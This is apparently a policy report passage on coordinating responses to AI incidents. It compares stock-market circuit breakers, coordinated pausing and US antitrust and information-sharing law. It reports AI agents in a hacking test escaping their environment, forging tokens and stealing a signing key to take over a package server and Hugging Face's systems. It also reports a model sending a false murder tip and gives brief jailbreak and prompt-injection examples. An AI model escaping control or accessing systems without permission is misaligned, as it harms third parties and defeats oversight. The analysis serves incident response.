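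The coordinator would decide which reports were urgent partly by estimating how much damage a model could do. Mehta estimates this as C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of outside systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has an R close to 0, so its score is also close to 0.

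OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum R for the most capable models and recalculating the score when a model's reach changes. But in early July OpenAI did not know that its agents' reach had changed, so it could not have told the coordinator. A coordinator should probably assume the worst about any model that has attacked its own test environment.

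Mehta presents all this as a voluntary pilot, because neither government body has the authority to require such reports or enforce a response. CERT/CC can't order an AI company to act either, but it can publish a notice without the company's agreement, which gives it some leverage.

### OpenAI's disclosure to JFrog

One flaw in the July incident was well suited to ordinary coordinated disclosure. It was in JFrog's Artifactory, the software that ran OpenAI's package server. On 26 June the agents sent Artifactory a genuine token along with a forged one that claimed administrator rights. Artifactory should have rejected the forged token because its digital signature was invalid, but instead it issued a new administrator token with a valid signature.

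OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after discovering that agents controlled the server. It didn't wait for a patch before protecting itself. While rebuilding the server, it blocked the route the agents had used and removed the shared password they had first exploited. The agents' first three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed.

But OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and early the next day the agents got out through a different flaw that neither company knew about. On 9 July they used another flaw to replace a trusted file in Artifactory's store with their own version. On 13 July they found a way to run commands on the server and stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Agents in another test used that key to retake the server on 19 July, which a patch alone would not have prevented.

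JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't say which event it means. If it means the event OpenAI opened on 5 July, the patches can only have covered flaws that the companies knew about, because the agents took control of the system again on 13 July.

For JFrog's other customers, disclosure worked well. JFrog announced a fix on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report and within CERT/CC's 45 days. Its cloud customers already had the fix, and it told customers who ran their own servers to upgrade. Willison (2026) noted that the release listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first named Artifactory in public on 28 July. A Dutch government advisory, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), followed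 three days later.

Publishing details of the Artifactory flaws before a fix was ready would have put JFrog's other customers at risk without helping Hugging Face. CERT/CC's advice might seem to require earlier publication, because OpenAI's agents were exploiting the flaws for part of those three weeks. But only OpenAI could stop them, and there is no public sign that anyone else was using the flaws.

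JFrog could fix bugs in its product, but not the underlying problem, which was that a large group of agents was working together to find any way out. Agents that had found one unknown flaw were likely to find more. Even an instant patch from JFrog on 6 July would have closed only the route OpenAI had already blocked. The better protection was to keep the tests switched off until OpenAI understood how its agents had taken over the server.

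## How stock markets halt trading together, and whether AI companies could

A stock exchange that stops trading can lose business to rivals that stay open, just as an AI company can when it withdraws a model. American exchanges still stop together within seconds if prices fall far enough, because they agreed on the conditions in advance. Their rule, called a market-wide circuit breaker, also sets how trading resumes. OpenAI made a mistake in restarting on 7 July 2026, when it resumed its hacking tests without understanding how its agents had taken over a server.

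### How the market-wide rule works

The rule follows the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. The thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the index's close on the previous trading day. People's Pundit Daily (2020) published the threshold levels for 12 March 2020, the day after the World Health Organization declared covid-19 a pandemic, and they imply a previous close of about 2,741.38.

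| Level | Fall | Index level on 12 March 2020 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2,741.38 × 0.93 = 2,549.48 | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13% | 2,741.38 × 0.87 = 2,385.00 | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 3 | 20% | 2,741.38 × 0.80 = 2,193.10 | All trading stops for the rest of the day |

According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), Levels 1 and 2 apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can stop trading only once a day. If the index falls 7% a second time after the market reopens, trading does not stop again unless the index is down 13% overall. After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall stops trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the exchanges, made the rule permanent in March 2022. According to its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice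 of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the 3:25 cut-off helps the market close in an orderly way at 4 p.m.

On 12 March the index crossed 2,549.48 at 9:35:44, less than six minutes after the market opened, and trading stopped. Reopening began 15 minutes later, at 9:50:44. Prices recovered a little, then fell again. At its lowest the index was down 9.58%, at roughly 2,479, which was 94 points above the second threshold, so trading continued until the close. The times come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' study of that month's four halts.

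Each stock reopens through an auction on the exchange that lists it. The exchange collects orders during the halt and looks for a single price at which buyers and sellers can trade. On two of the NYSE group's markets, if that price falls outside set limits, software widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. After each of the four halts in March 2020, every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end.

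The market-wide rule doesn't cover a collapse in a single company's shares, so the exchanges also use price bands under a plan called limit up-limit down. Software sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies, and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock alone pauses for five minutes. Of the 101 such pauses on 9 and 12 March 2020, only three involved S&P 500 stocks. The SEC has approved bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expect to start on 6 December 2026, according to their filing under the plan.

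AI companies would need both kinds of stop. Most incidents concern one model or one test and call for something like a price band. A joint stop would be for the rare incident that affects several developers at once.

### How rival exchanges stop at the same moment

Each exchange has its own copy of the rule, and the SEC approves them all. After the SEC approved the NYSE's permanent version, FINRA, the brokers' body, proposed the same change to its own rulebook, according to a later SEC notice. Because these rules are already in place, nobody has to negotiate or ask a lawyer on the day of a crash.

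The exchanges also use the same index value. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, recalculates it every second. A shared data service compares that value with the day's thresholds and alerts every market when the index crosses one. The exchange that lists each stock then sends a halt notice for that stock. In March 2020 this halted trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). Around 5,000 options trades still went through, and the options exchanges cancelled them.

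Whenever a halt looked likely, the NYSE also opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses that settle trades. Each time, it opened the call before the index had fallen 7% and kept it open until every stock was trading again. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where futures on the index trade, didn't receive the automatic messages. Its staff heard about each halt on the call and manually stopped trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime, and the CME let those trades stand.

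The CME's role in this is probably the most useful precedent for AI companies. AI companies have no automatic signal, but each could put someone on a call who already has the authority to stop a test.

The exchanges test the system four times a year. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse the day after a 20% fall, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening. They agreed on a common plan in March 2020, the month of the real halts. Since 2022, the largest trading firms have had to take part in at least one test a year and report any messages they couldn't process. The exchanges must also send the SEC a report within six months of any halt.

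S&P calculates the index at three data centers, but when the MWCB Working Group reported in 2021, there was no independent backup, which the group called a single point of failure. S&P said it intended to have a separate organization calculate the index as well.

### Why the exchanges kept changing the thresholds

Exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential commission concluded that designing halts in advance was better than depending on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19%.

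Share prices then rose for years, so a fall of the same number of points became a much smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, trading stopped after a fall of only 4.54%. SEC staff found that the market had fallen that far on 11 other days since 1945. The market reopened after half an hour, kept falling and closed early. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%.

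AI companies could easily repeat the mistake of 1997 by agreeing to stop after a fixed number of incidents or alerts. They would reach that number more often every year simply because they were running more agents.

The new thresholds were too high to trigger a market-wide halt during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% that afternoon and rebounded within minutes, while a few shares traded for as little as a penny. A slightly deeper fall wouldn't have triggered a halt either, because the 10% threshold didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash began at 2:32.

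Some markets slowed trading under their own rules while others carried on. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, regulators thought this mismatch might have worsened the shortage of buyers. A five-second pause may have helped. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the CME's software stopped trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract at 2:45:28, after which selling pressure eased and prices steadied.

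Regulators responded within weeks with halts for individual stocks. WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp* reports that a move of 10% within five minutes triggered a halt. Price bands later replaced these halts. In 2012 the SEC approved the current market-wide thresholds, which are based on the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow, and shortened the halts at the first two thresholds to 15 minutes.

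### Whether the halts help

The working group concluded that the halts of March 2020 worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without doing harm. The exchanges and FINRA wrote the study with advisers from large trading firms, so they were judging their own system. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is similarly positive and comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body.

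The SEC agreed that the halt mechanism had worked and saw no sign of harm, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether the halts calmed the market. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market opening, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed. Prices also usually swing most in the morning and settle later, so they might have settled without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which used detailed trading records from the same month, found that prices moved more sharply just after reopening, but also that people traded more and bought more of the hardest-hit stocks.

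Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) raise the main theoretical objection to market halts in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They compared a mathematical model of a stock market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model know they can't sell during a halt, so they become less willing to hold shares as one approaches. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer still. Traders call this the magnet effect.

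In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that the researchers checked the model against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased and prices swung more, and the swings grew faster the closer it got. These data fit the model's predictions well, but they don't prove that the threshold was responsible, because big falls are turbulent with or without a circuit breaker.

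The working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index kept falling after each of the four halts, and that on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. This isn't a very good test, because a threshold could pull prices towards it without holding them there, and four halts in ten days are too few to show whether the effect exists.

In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities abolished the rule almost immediately. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and contributed to larger price swings.

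Hui Chen, who led the research on the magnet effect, told Vereckey that China's threshold was too tight for a market that normally moves a lot. The small gap between the two thresholds probably made the problem worse. Chen also advised regulators against relying on price alone and suggested looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* makes a related proposal to base halts on volatility instead of the size of the price drop. This weakened the magnet effect in the paper's model.

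### Coordinated pausing, proposed in 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed something similar for AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), when developers were starting to test models for dangerous abilities. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
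4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only after meeting set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise a joint pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause in defined circumstances. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

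No group of developers has publicly adopted the scheme, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the Joint Commitment requires a joint stop. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers part of the third step by letting members tell one another about dangerous abilities, but its published terms don't mention pausing.

Something close to the voluntary version happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to stop its own cybersecurity tests, though the two companies had no known agreement to do this. Irregular is a rough parallel to the shared auditor, because it switched off its faulty exercise for every developer at once.

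Coordinated pausing starts with a test result, so developers might have weeks to discuss it. In a live incident, the model is already doing damage, so developers would need to settle most of the details beforehand.

### What an AI version would need

The table sets out one possible design, based on what went wrong in July. Its numbers are suggestions, since nobody has tried it.

| Part | Stock market | AI companies |
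|---|---|---|
| Signal | The S&P 500, updated every second | Matching evidence in the records of two organisations |
| Threshold | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Agents control a system they had no permission to use, and still have access or got in by an unknown route |
| Scope | All US-listed stocks and their options | Tests or features of the same kind, at companies with the same weakness |
| Duration | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | 24 hours for tests and one hour for public services, unless renewed |
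| Restart test | An auction finds a price | The company can explain the cause and has failed to repeat the incident |
| Authority | Exchange rules approved by the SEC | An incident lead at each company, with power to act alone |

A fifteen-minute halt would be too short for most AI incidents. Traders can read the news and reconsider a price in that time, but an AI company may still be looking for the right logs. A one-day stop is more realistic for tests, because Anthropic's first search of past tests took about that long. That search missed some records, so a company might have to extend the stop.

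The criteria for restarting matter more than the length of the halt. A market reopens automatically through an auction, and if buyers are scarce, the auction produces a lower price. An AI company has no similar signal to warn it that it has restarted too early. The team waiting for the test results shouldn't approve the restart, and the first runs should be few enough for staff to watch live.

Public services should instead restart by default, as markets do, if nobody renews the stop after an hour. Otherwise a cautious company could leave customers waiting indefinitely because no executive wanted to be responsible for restarting the service.

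Nobody can order AI developers to stop the way the SEC can order a halt in trading, so each developer would have to decide for itself. It could decide quickly if its incident lead were allowed to act without first reaching the chief executive. This doesn't settle whether competitors may lawfully agree to such a plan.

### Three possible triggers

Exchanges had decades of prices to help them choose a threshold. In 2021, the working group counted only 16 times since 1962 that the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% or more during a day. AI companies have only a handful of well-documented incidents, mostly from the summer of 2026, but these are enough to show problems with some obvious triggers.

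A halt could be triggered by **confirmed unauthorised access by agents**. If this trigger covered only outside victims, it would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the two companies didn't match their evidence until the intrusion was over. If it also covered the developer's own systems, it would have applied on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of its server. OpenAI already interrupted its tests then, so the trigger would have made a difference only if it came with stricter conditions for restarting them.

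Most false alarms would be real but minor incidents. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in every 47,000. If every incident triggered an industry-wide stop, that rate would produce about 21 stops per million runs. Many would be unnecessary, such as a stop for the UK AI Security Institute's incident of 28 July, which staff contained within about an hour. The threshold in the table therefore requires that agents still have access or got in by an unexplained route.

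A competitor or criminal could try to fake an incident by planting a developer's hostname in its own logs. Requiring a match in the developer's records would defeat the simplest version of this, but it would also let the developer avoid the trigger by being slow to check. An AI company can leave an incident unconfirmed for days and has a commercial reason to do so, whereas investors can't stop an index from falling by ignoring it. One solution is for the other companies to treat the incident as confirmed if the developer can't rule out a match within, say, four hours. A neutral coordinator would have to screen out nuisance claims first.

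**A jailbreak that works on several companies' models** would be an easy trigger to check, but it would set off halts far too easily. The two jailbreaks of April 2025 would have triggered one despite their low severity. Anyone can look for another, so a prankster could shut down much of the industry. The trigger would need to require evidence that attackers were already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm. Even then, the companies should first try a filter or switch off the feature that makes the attack dangerous.

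**A sudden rise in security alerts** is the closest equivalent to a falling index, because software can count alerts and report them immediately. But companies set their monitors differently, and a company with sensitive monitors would cause the most stops and might be tempted to make them less sensitive. Hacking tests, which are supposed to produce alarming activity, could also trigger a stop, as could outsiders who flood a monitor with suspicious requests.

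Combining several companies' figures would make the count harder to distort. The exchanges preferred an index to a single investment product for much the same reason. In December 2020, for example, the price of the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and back in less than a second. But responders couldn't tell which system to stop even from a combined count. It would be more useful as a signal to open a conference call early, as the NYSE does.

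### What a stop would cost users

Investors still own their shares during a trading halt and can usually cancel their orders. Someone who depends on an AI service may lose a working day, and an agent stopped halfway through a task could leave a customer's database inconsistent. Users should at least be able to save their work and cancel unfinished tasks. They also need to know when to expect news. The NYSE's notice on 18 March 2020 gave the reopening time to the second. No AI company could promise that, but a company could give the time of its next update.

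A joint stop is especially hard on users because businesses can often switch to another AI service when one fails, but not when they all stop at once. It could also hurt the people responding to the incident. Hugging Face relied on AI to read its logs, and a general shutdown of hosted models would hamper the next victim's investigation while attackers could still use downloaded models. Any agreement should exempt incident responders and services where an interruption could endanger someone.

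The scope should be narrow because the less a stop costs, the less damage it has to prevent to be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, D the damage per hour that a stop would prevent in a genuine incident, and C the cost of the stop per hour. Stopping is worthwhile when p × D is greater than C. Suppose one alarm in ten is genuine. If stopping a public service costs its users $5 million an hour, the stop has to prevent more than $50 million of damage an hour in a genuine incident. If stopping a test costs the developer $50,000 an hour, it has to prevent more than $500,000 an hour.

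ExploitGym, the test that led to the July intrusion, had no customers. Companies could therefore start with an agreement that covers only hacking tests and similar experiments. If they stopped a test by mistake, developers would lose some time and computing power, and the release of a new model might be delayed, but the public wouldn't lose a service they rely on.

### Where the comparison fails

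A share price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers believe, and it moves without anyone having to admit a mistake. AI has no comparable shared measure of danger. The best evidence is usually in the private records of the company that would lose the most by stopping, and a person has to find it.

Exchanges also have a stronger reason than AI companies to stop together. They all trade the same shares, so a halt on one achieves little if investors can keep selling on another, as regulators suspected after the flash crash. If one AI company stops a runaway agent, a competitor's unaffected model doesn't make the incident worse. In July OpenAI could have stopped the intrusion alone. A joint stop helps only if several companies have the same weakness, or if an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another.

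Switching off an AI model also stops less of the harm than halting trading does. A trading halt stops panic selling, but after a company switches off a model, stolen passwords still work and malicious software stays on infected machines. Companies would need to revoke credentials and warn victims while they shut the model down.

AI has no central exchange, whereas almost all trading in American shares goes through firms that the SEC regulates. Developers abroad could ignore an American agreement, and anyone can run a downloaded model without the developer's permission. The closest equivalent to an exchange is probably a large cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These providers rent computers to many AI companies and could quickly cut off a customer's agents. But all three also sell AI models, so they would be deciding whether to shut down a competitor.

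## What current law lets competitors share and do

US antitrust law restricts warnings between competitors much less than agreements about what they will do next. A company that discovers an attack can almost always tell the victim, and can usually tell its competitors too if it keeps to the facts of the attack. Agreeing to stop together is riskier, because antitrust law treats most such agreements harshly. When American exchanges halt trading together, they follow rules that their regulator has approved, but AI companies would have only an agreement among themselves.

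### Which agreements are illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

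Courts usually treat agreements to limit output like price fixing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright. The Court made an exception in that case and weighed the effects, because college football teams have to agree on some things before they can play one another. It still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies can sell their models without agreeing on anything, so they would find it harder to claim the same exception.

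Safety is also a difficult defence. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court firmly rejected the argument. Felstead doubts that courts would accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, but thinks they might be more lenient about AI, because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. Companies responding to a live incident could argue more modestly that one product is causing harm now. That argument is stronger than the engineers', but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test it in court.

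The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, and DOJ can prosecute the worst offences as crimes. State attorneys general can sue even if both agencies decide not to. Customers who lost money can also sue, often as a group, and if they win, courts award them three times their losses. If a court found that a joint stop was illegal and cost users $5 million an hour for six hours, it could award them $90 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it.

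### Which joint actions carry the most risk

The table ranks what companies might do during an incident, from lowest to highest legal risk. The ranking is a judgement, since courts do not appear to have dealt with a case like this.

| Action | Main legal consideration | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send a stolen token or a hostname to the company it affects | It helps the victim and reveals nothing about prices or plans | Very low |
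| Compare indicators with competitors | A long list of accounts could reveal who a company's customers are | Low |
| Stop one's own model after a competitor's warning | There is no agreement, if the decision is really independent | Low |
| Share transcripts or details of safeguards | They may reveal how a product works or what is coming next | Low to moderate |
| Agree on an embargo | It is an agreement, but about publication and not about products | Low to moderate |
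| Agree to suspend one kind of internal test | It limits development, though no customer loses a service | Moderate |
| Agree to refuse the same customer | A court could call it a group boycott | High |
| Agree to withdraw products | It limits output | Highest |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company's unilateral decision to stop its own model because of what a competitor has told it. Anthropic, for example, had its own reason to stop its cybersecurity tests in July, which was to check whether its models had done the same thing.

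The difference is less obvious when the companies have spoken by phone. A court can infer an agreement from calls, messages and what the companies did afterwards, even if nobody signed anything. Suppose that Northlake, the invented developer from the earlier example, tells a rival that it has stopped a test because of a flaw in software they both use. The rival checks its own copy, finds the flaw and stops too. Each company has acted on facts, and its records should show that. If Northlake's duty lead instead says "we'll stay down until Monday if you do", and the rival agrees, they have made the kind of bargain that antitrust law prohibits. Northlake would also do better not to ask "Are you going to stop?", because that is a question about a competitor's future plans.

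This is a problem for any plan modelled on stock market halts. If companies sign a plan that requires them to stop once two organisations' records match, they have made an agreement in advance, even if an incident lead at each company switches off the model. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as duties to notify, verification and consequences for not complying, would also prove the agreement in court.

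A weaker plan would be much safer legally. Its members would promise to warn one another and to keep someone on duty with the authority to stop a model, but each company would decide for itself whether to stop its own. Some might choose not to, which would matter most if an attacker were moving from one company's model to the next.

Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to hire the same auditor separately than for the companies to make a direct agreement. But one company's failed test could still stop another company's work.

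### Guidelines, reviews and voluntary agreements

In April 2014, DOJ and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They had found that some companies were reluctant to share threat information with competitors because of legal advice, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A company can rely on the statement immediately, without asking anyone. But the statement covers only information sharing, and it gives only the two federal agencies' view of the law. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can take a different view.

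The two agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the court decisions, but it removed a public explanation of how officials would analyse a joint project, along with "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to do harm. The largest AI developers may not have lost much protection, because the general safety zone applied only to partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%. A cautious lawyer might still notice that the most favourable official document on the subject had been withdrawn.

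By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for clearer rules on AI safety. As of late July the agencies had not issued any guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, who voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, has since become the FTC's chair, so the agencies may be sympathetic.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps companies that do research together by requiring courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, and may let a company recover its legal fees. According to Just Security, the Act's notification process seldom suits urgent work on AI security, where there may be no formal contract to report. The process would better suit a permanent project, such as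 a jointly built tool for matching indicators. The Act can't protect a joint stop, because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

Companies can also describe a plan to DOJ and ask for its view, a procedure called a business review, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, which is too slow to help once an incident has begun, but companies could submit a playbook for review well before they needed it. A favourable reply wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, but it would give the lawyer on duty during an incident something to cite.

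Government-sponsored voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act could protect much more, possibly including a joint stop. The government brings companies together for a purpose connected with national defence, and they write plans of action. Anyone who acts within an approved plan has a defence against antitrust claims. Before a plan takes effect, DOJ must find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition or without a plan.

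These agreements take a long time to set up. The U.S. Code requires officials using the President's delegated power to consult DOJ and the FTC at least ten days before they consult industry. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to seek such agreements with nuclear fuel companies. A DOJ notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows that the department cleared a set of plans on 17 April 2026, almost eleven months later.

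Once a plan is in force, companies can act on it as soon as they need to. The plan would also be fairly durable, because the provision on voluntary agreements is exempt from the expiry date that applies to most of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The main uncertainty is whether an AI incident would count as national defence. An AI agent's attack on the power grid probably would, but its theft of the answers to a test might not.

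### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress turned the agencies' 2014 reassurance into law the following year. People often call the law CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA. The 2015 Act is the most useful protection for a live incident because a company that meets its conditions is protected without having to apply, notify anyone or wait.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* contains the main permissions. Companies may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. The legal definition of an indicator covers more than the technical traces that security staff usually have in mind. The U.S. Code (2024) includes methods of defeating a security control, and the bill text on the Cyber Policy Portal also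 lists the harm an incident has caused and any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it. A defensive measure is an action or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat.

The antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange this material and help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. It covers federal antitrust law and any state antitrust law consistent with federal law, so it is broader than the 2014 statement. It would allow Northlake to send a rival its indicators, explain how it shut the agent out, and lend the rival an engineer.

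The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) doesn't let companies use the exemption to fix prices, organize boycotts, divide up a market, or exchange customer lists, price and cost information or future competitive plans. The Act protects companies that exchange defensive measures, but it doesn't necessarily protect an agreement to adopt them. A lawyer could argue that switching off a dangerous model is a defensive measure and that stopping together is a form of assistance, but companies would be unwise to rely on that argument to withdraw a product jointly.

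A company also needs written consent before it applies a defensive measure to someone else's system. If Hugging Face had traced the July intrusion to OpenAI's package server, the Act would not have authorised it to disable the server. Companies could sign that consent in advance so that outside responders can act at once.

Besides the antitrust exemption, the Act provides a liability shield. Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. The shield doesn't cover the conduct that made sharing necessary, so Hugging Face, for example, could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in. To be protected when sending material to the federal government, a company generally has to use the prescribed route through the Department of Homeland Security.

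The Act also restricts what government may do with the information. Officials can't release it under freedom of information laws, and generally can't use it to regulate a company's lawful activities. They can use it to prosecute certain offences, including computer fraud. That exception may worry a developer whose agents have broken into another company's servers, although prosecutors would normally have to show intent.

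The Act does not require a company to share an indicator or to act on one, so a competitor that ignores an urgent warning has not violated this law.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must also remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows is personal information about a specific individual. It can do this by hand or with software. Northlake could leave in the name of the storage account its agent used, but would have to remove a bystander's email address from the same log. Both sides must protect the material from unauthorised access. The recipient must also respect any lawful restriction the sender puts on it, which could give a Traffic Light Protocol label some of the legal force it lacks by itself.

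### Credentials, jailbreaks and misaligned agents

Whether the 2015 Act applies depends mainly on its definition of a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2020) defines this as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that only break a consumer's terms of service or licence.

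**A stolen credential** easily qualifies as an indicator because someone is using it, or could use it, to enter a system without permission. The law would have covered OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 20 July and Hugging Face's reply about the hostname and the storage account. A sender should include only as much of the credential as the recipient needs, because an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" the threat.

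**A jailbreak** may fall under the Act, depending on what it does. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent forward its user's private emails, the jailbreak threatens the confidentiality of information, and the Act should cover a warning about it. If someone uses a jailbreak to write malware and attacks a hospital with it, the connection is less direct but still fairly strong. The case for coverage is weaker if the jailbreak only makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison. That could be far more dangerous than a leaked email, but no computer system is under attack, and the user may have done nothing to any system except break the chatbot's terms of service. The two jailbreaks of April 2025 worked against many companies' models and for many purposes, so a lawyer could have argued either way about whether the Act covered warnings about them.

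**A misaligned agent with no outside attacker** can fit the definition, which requires an unauthorised effort but not a human behind it. When OpenAI's agents took control of Hugging Face's servers, they harmed those servers' security whether or not anyone had told them to. Some of the listed kinds of indicator involve "malicious" activity, and lawyers could argue at length about whether an agent can be malicious. Companies can avoid that argument by relying on the parts of the definition that cover methods of defeating security controls and the harm an incident caused, which don't mention malice.

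The Act is much less helpful when a misaligned agent does damage without breaking into anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip through a public form. The tip arguably corrupted the police's information, but sending it required no unauthorised access. An agent that deceives its users or quietly sabotages a safety experiment could be just as hard to fit within the definition, though other developers would want to hear about such incidents.

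Commentators disagree about how well the Act suits AI. Just Security describes it as a law for traditional cybersecurity that doesn't cover the new risks. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that its current wording covers sharing between frontier developers, but would prefer an explicit rule. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that they would benefit from an update. Daniel's view seems more accurate for the incidents of summer 2026, because most were break-ins.

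### An Act that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act was written to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The February renewal extended the Act to the end of September without changing its substance (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). A temporary funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

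The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it will lapse on Friday the eleventh unless Congress acts again. If it lapsed and an agent escaped on Saturday morning, a company's lawyers would have to work out their legal position on the sort of weekend that caused so much trouble in July.

Companies can't be sure whether a later renewal will cover what they share while the law has lapsed. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date, which should protect companies that kept sharing in the autumn of 2025, though they could not have counted on that at the time.

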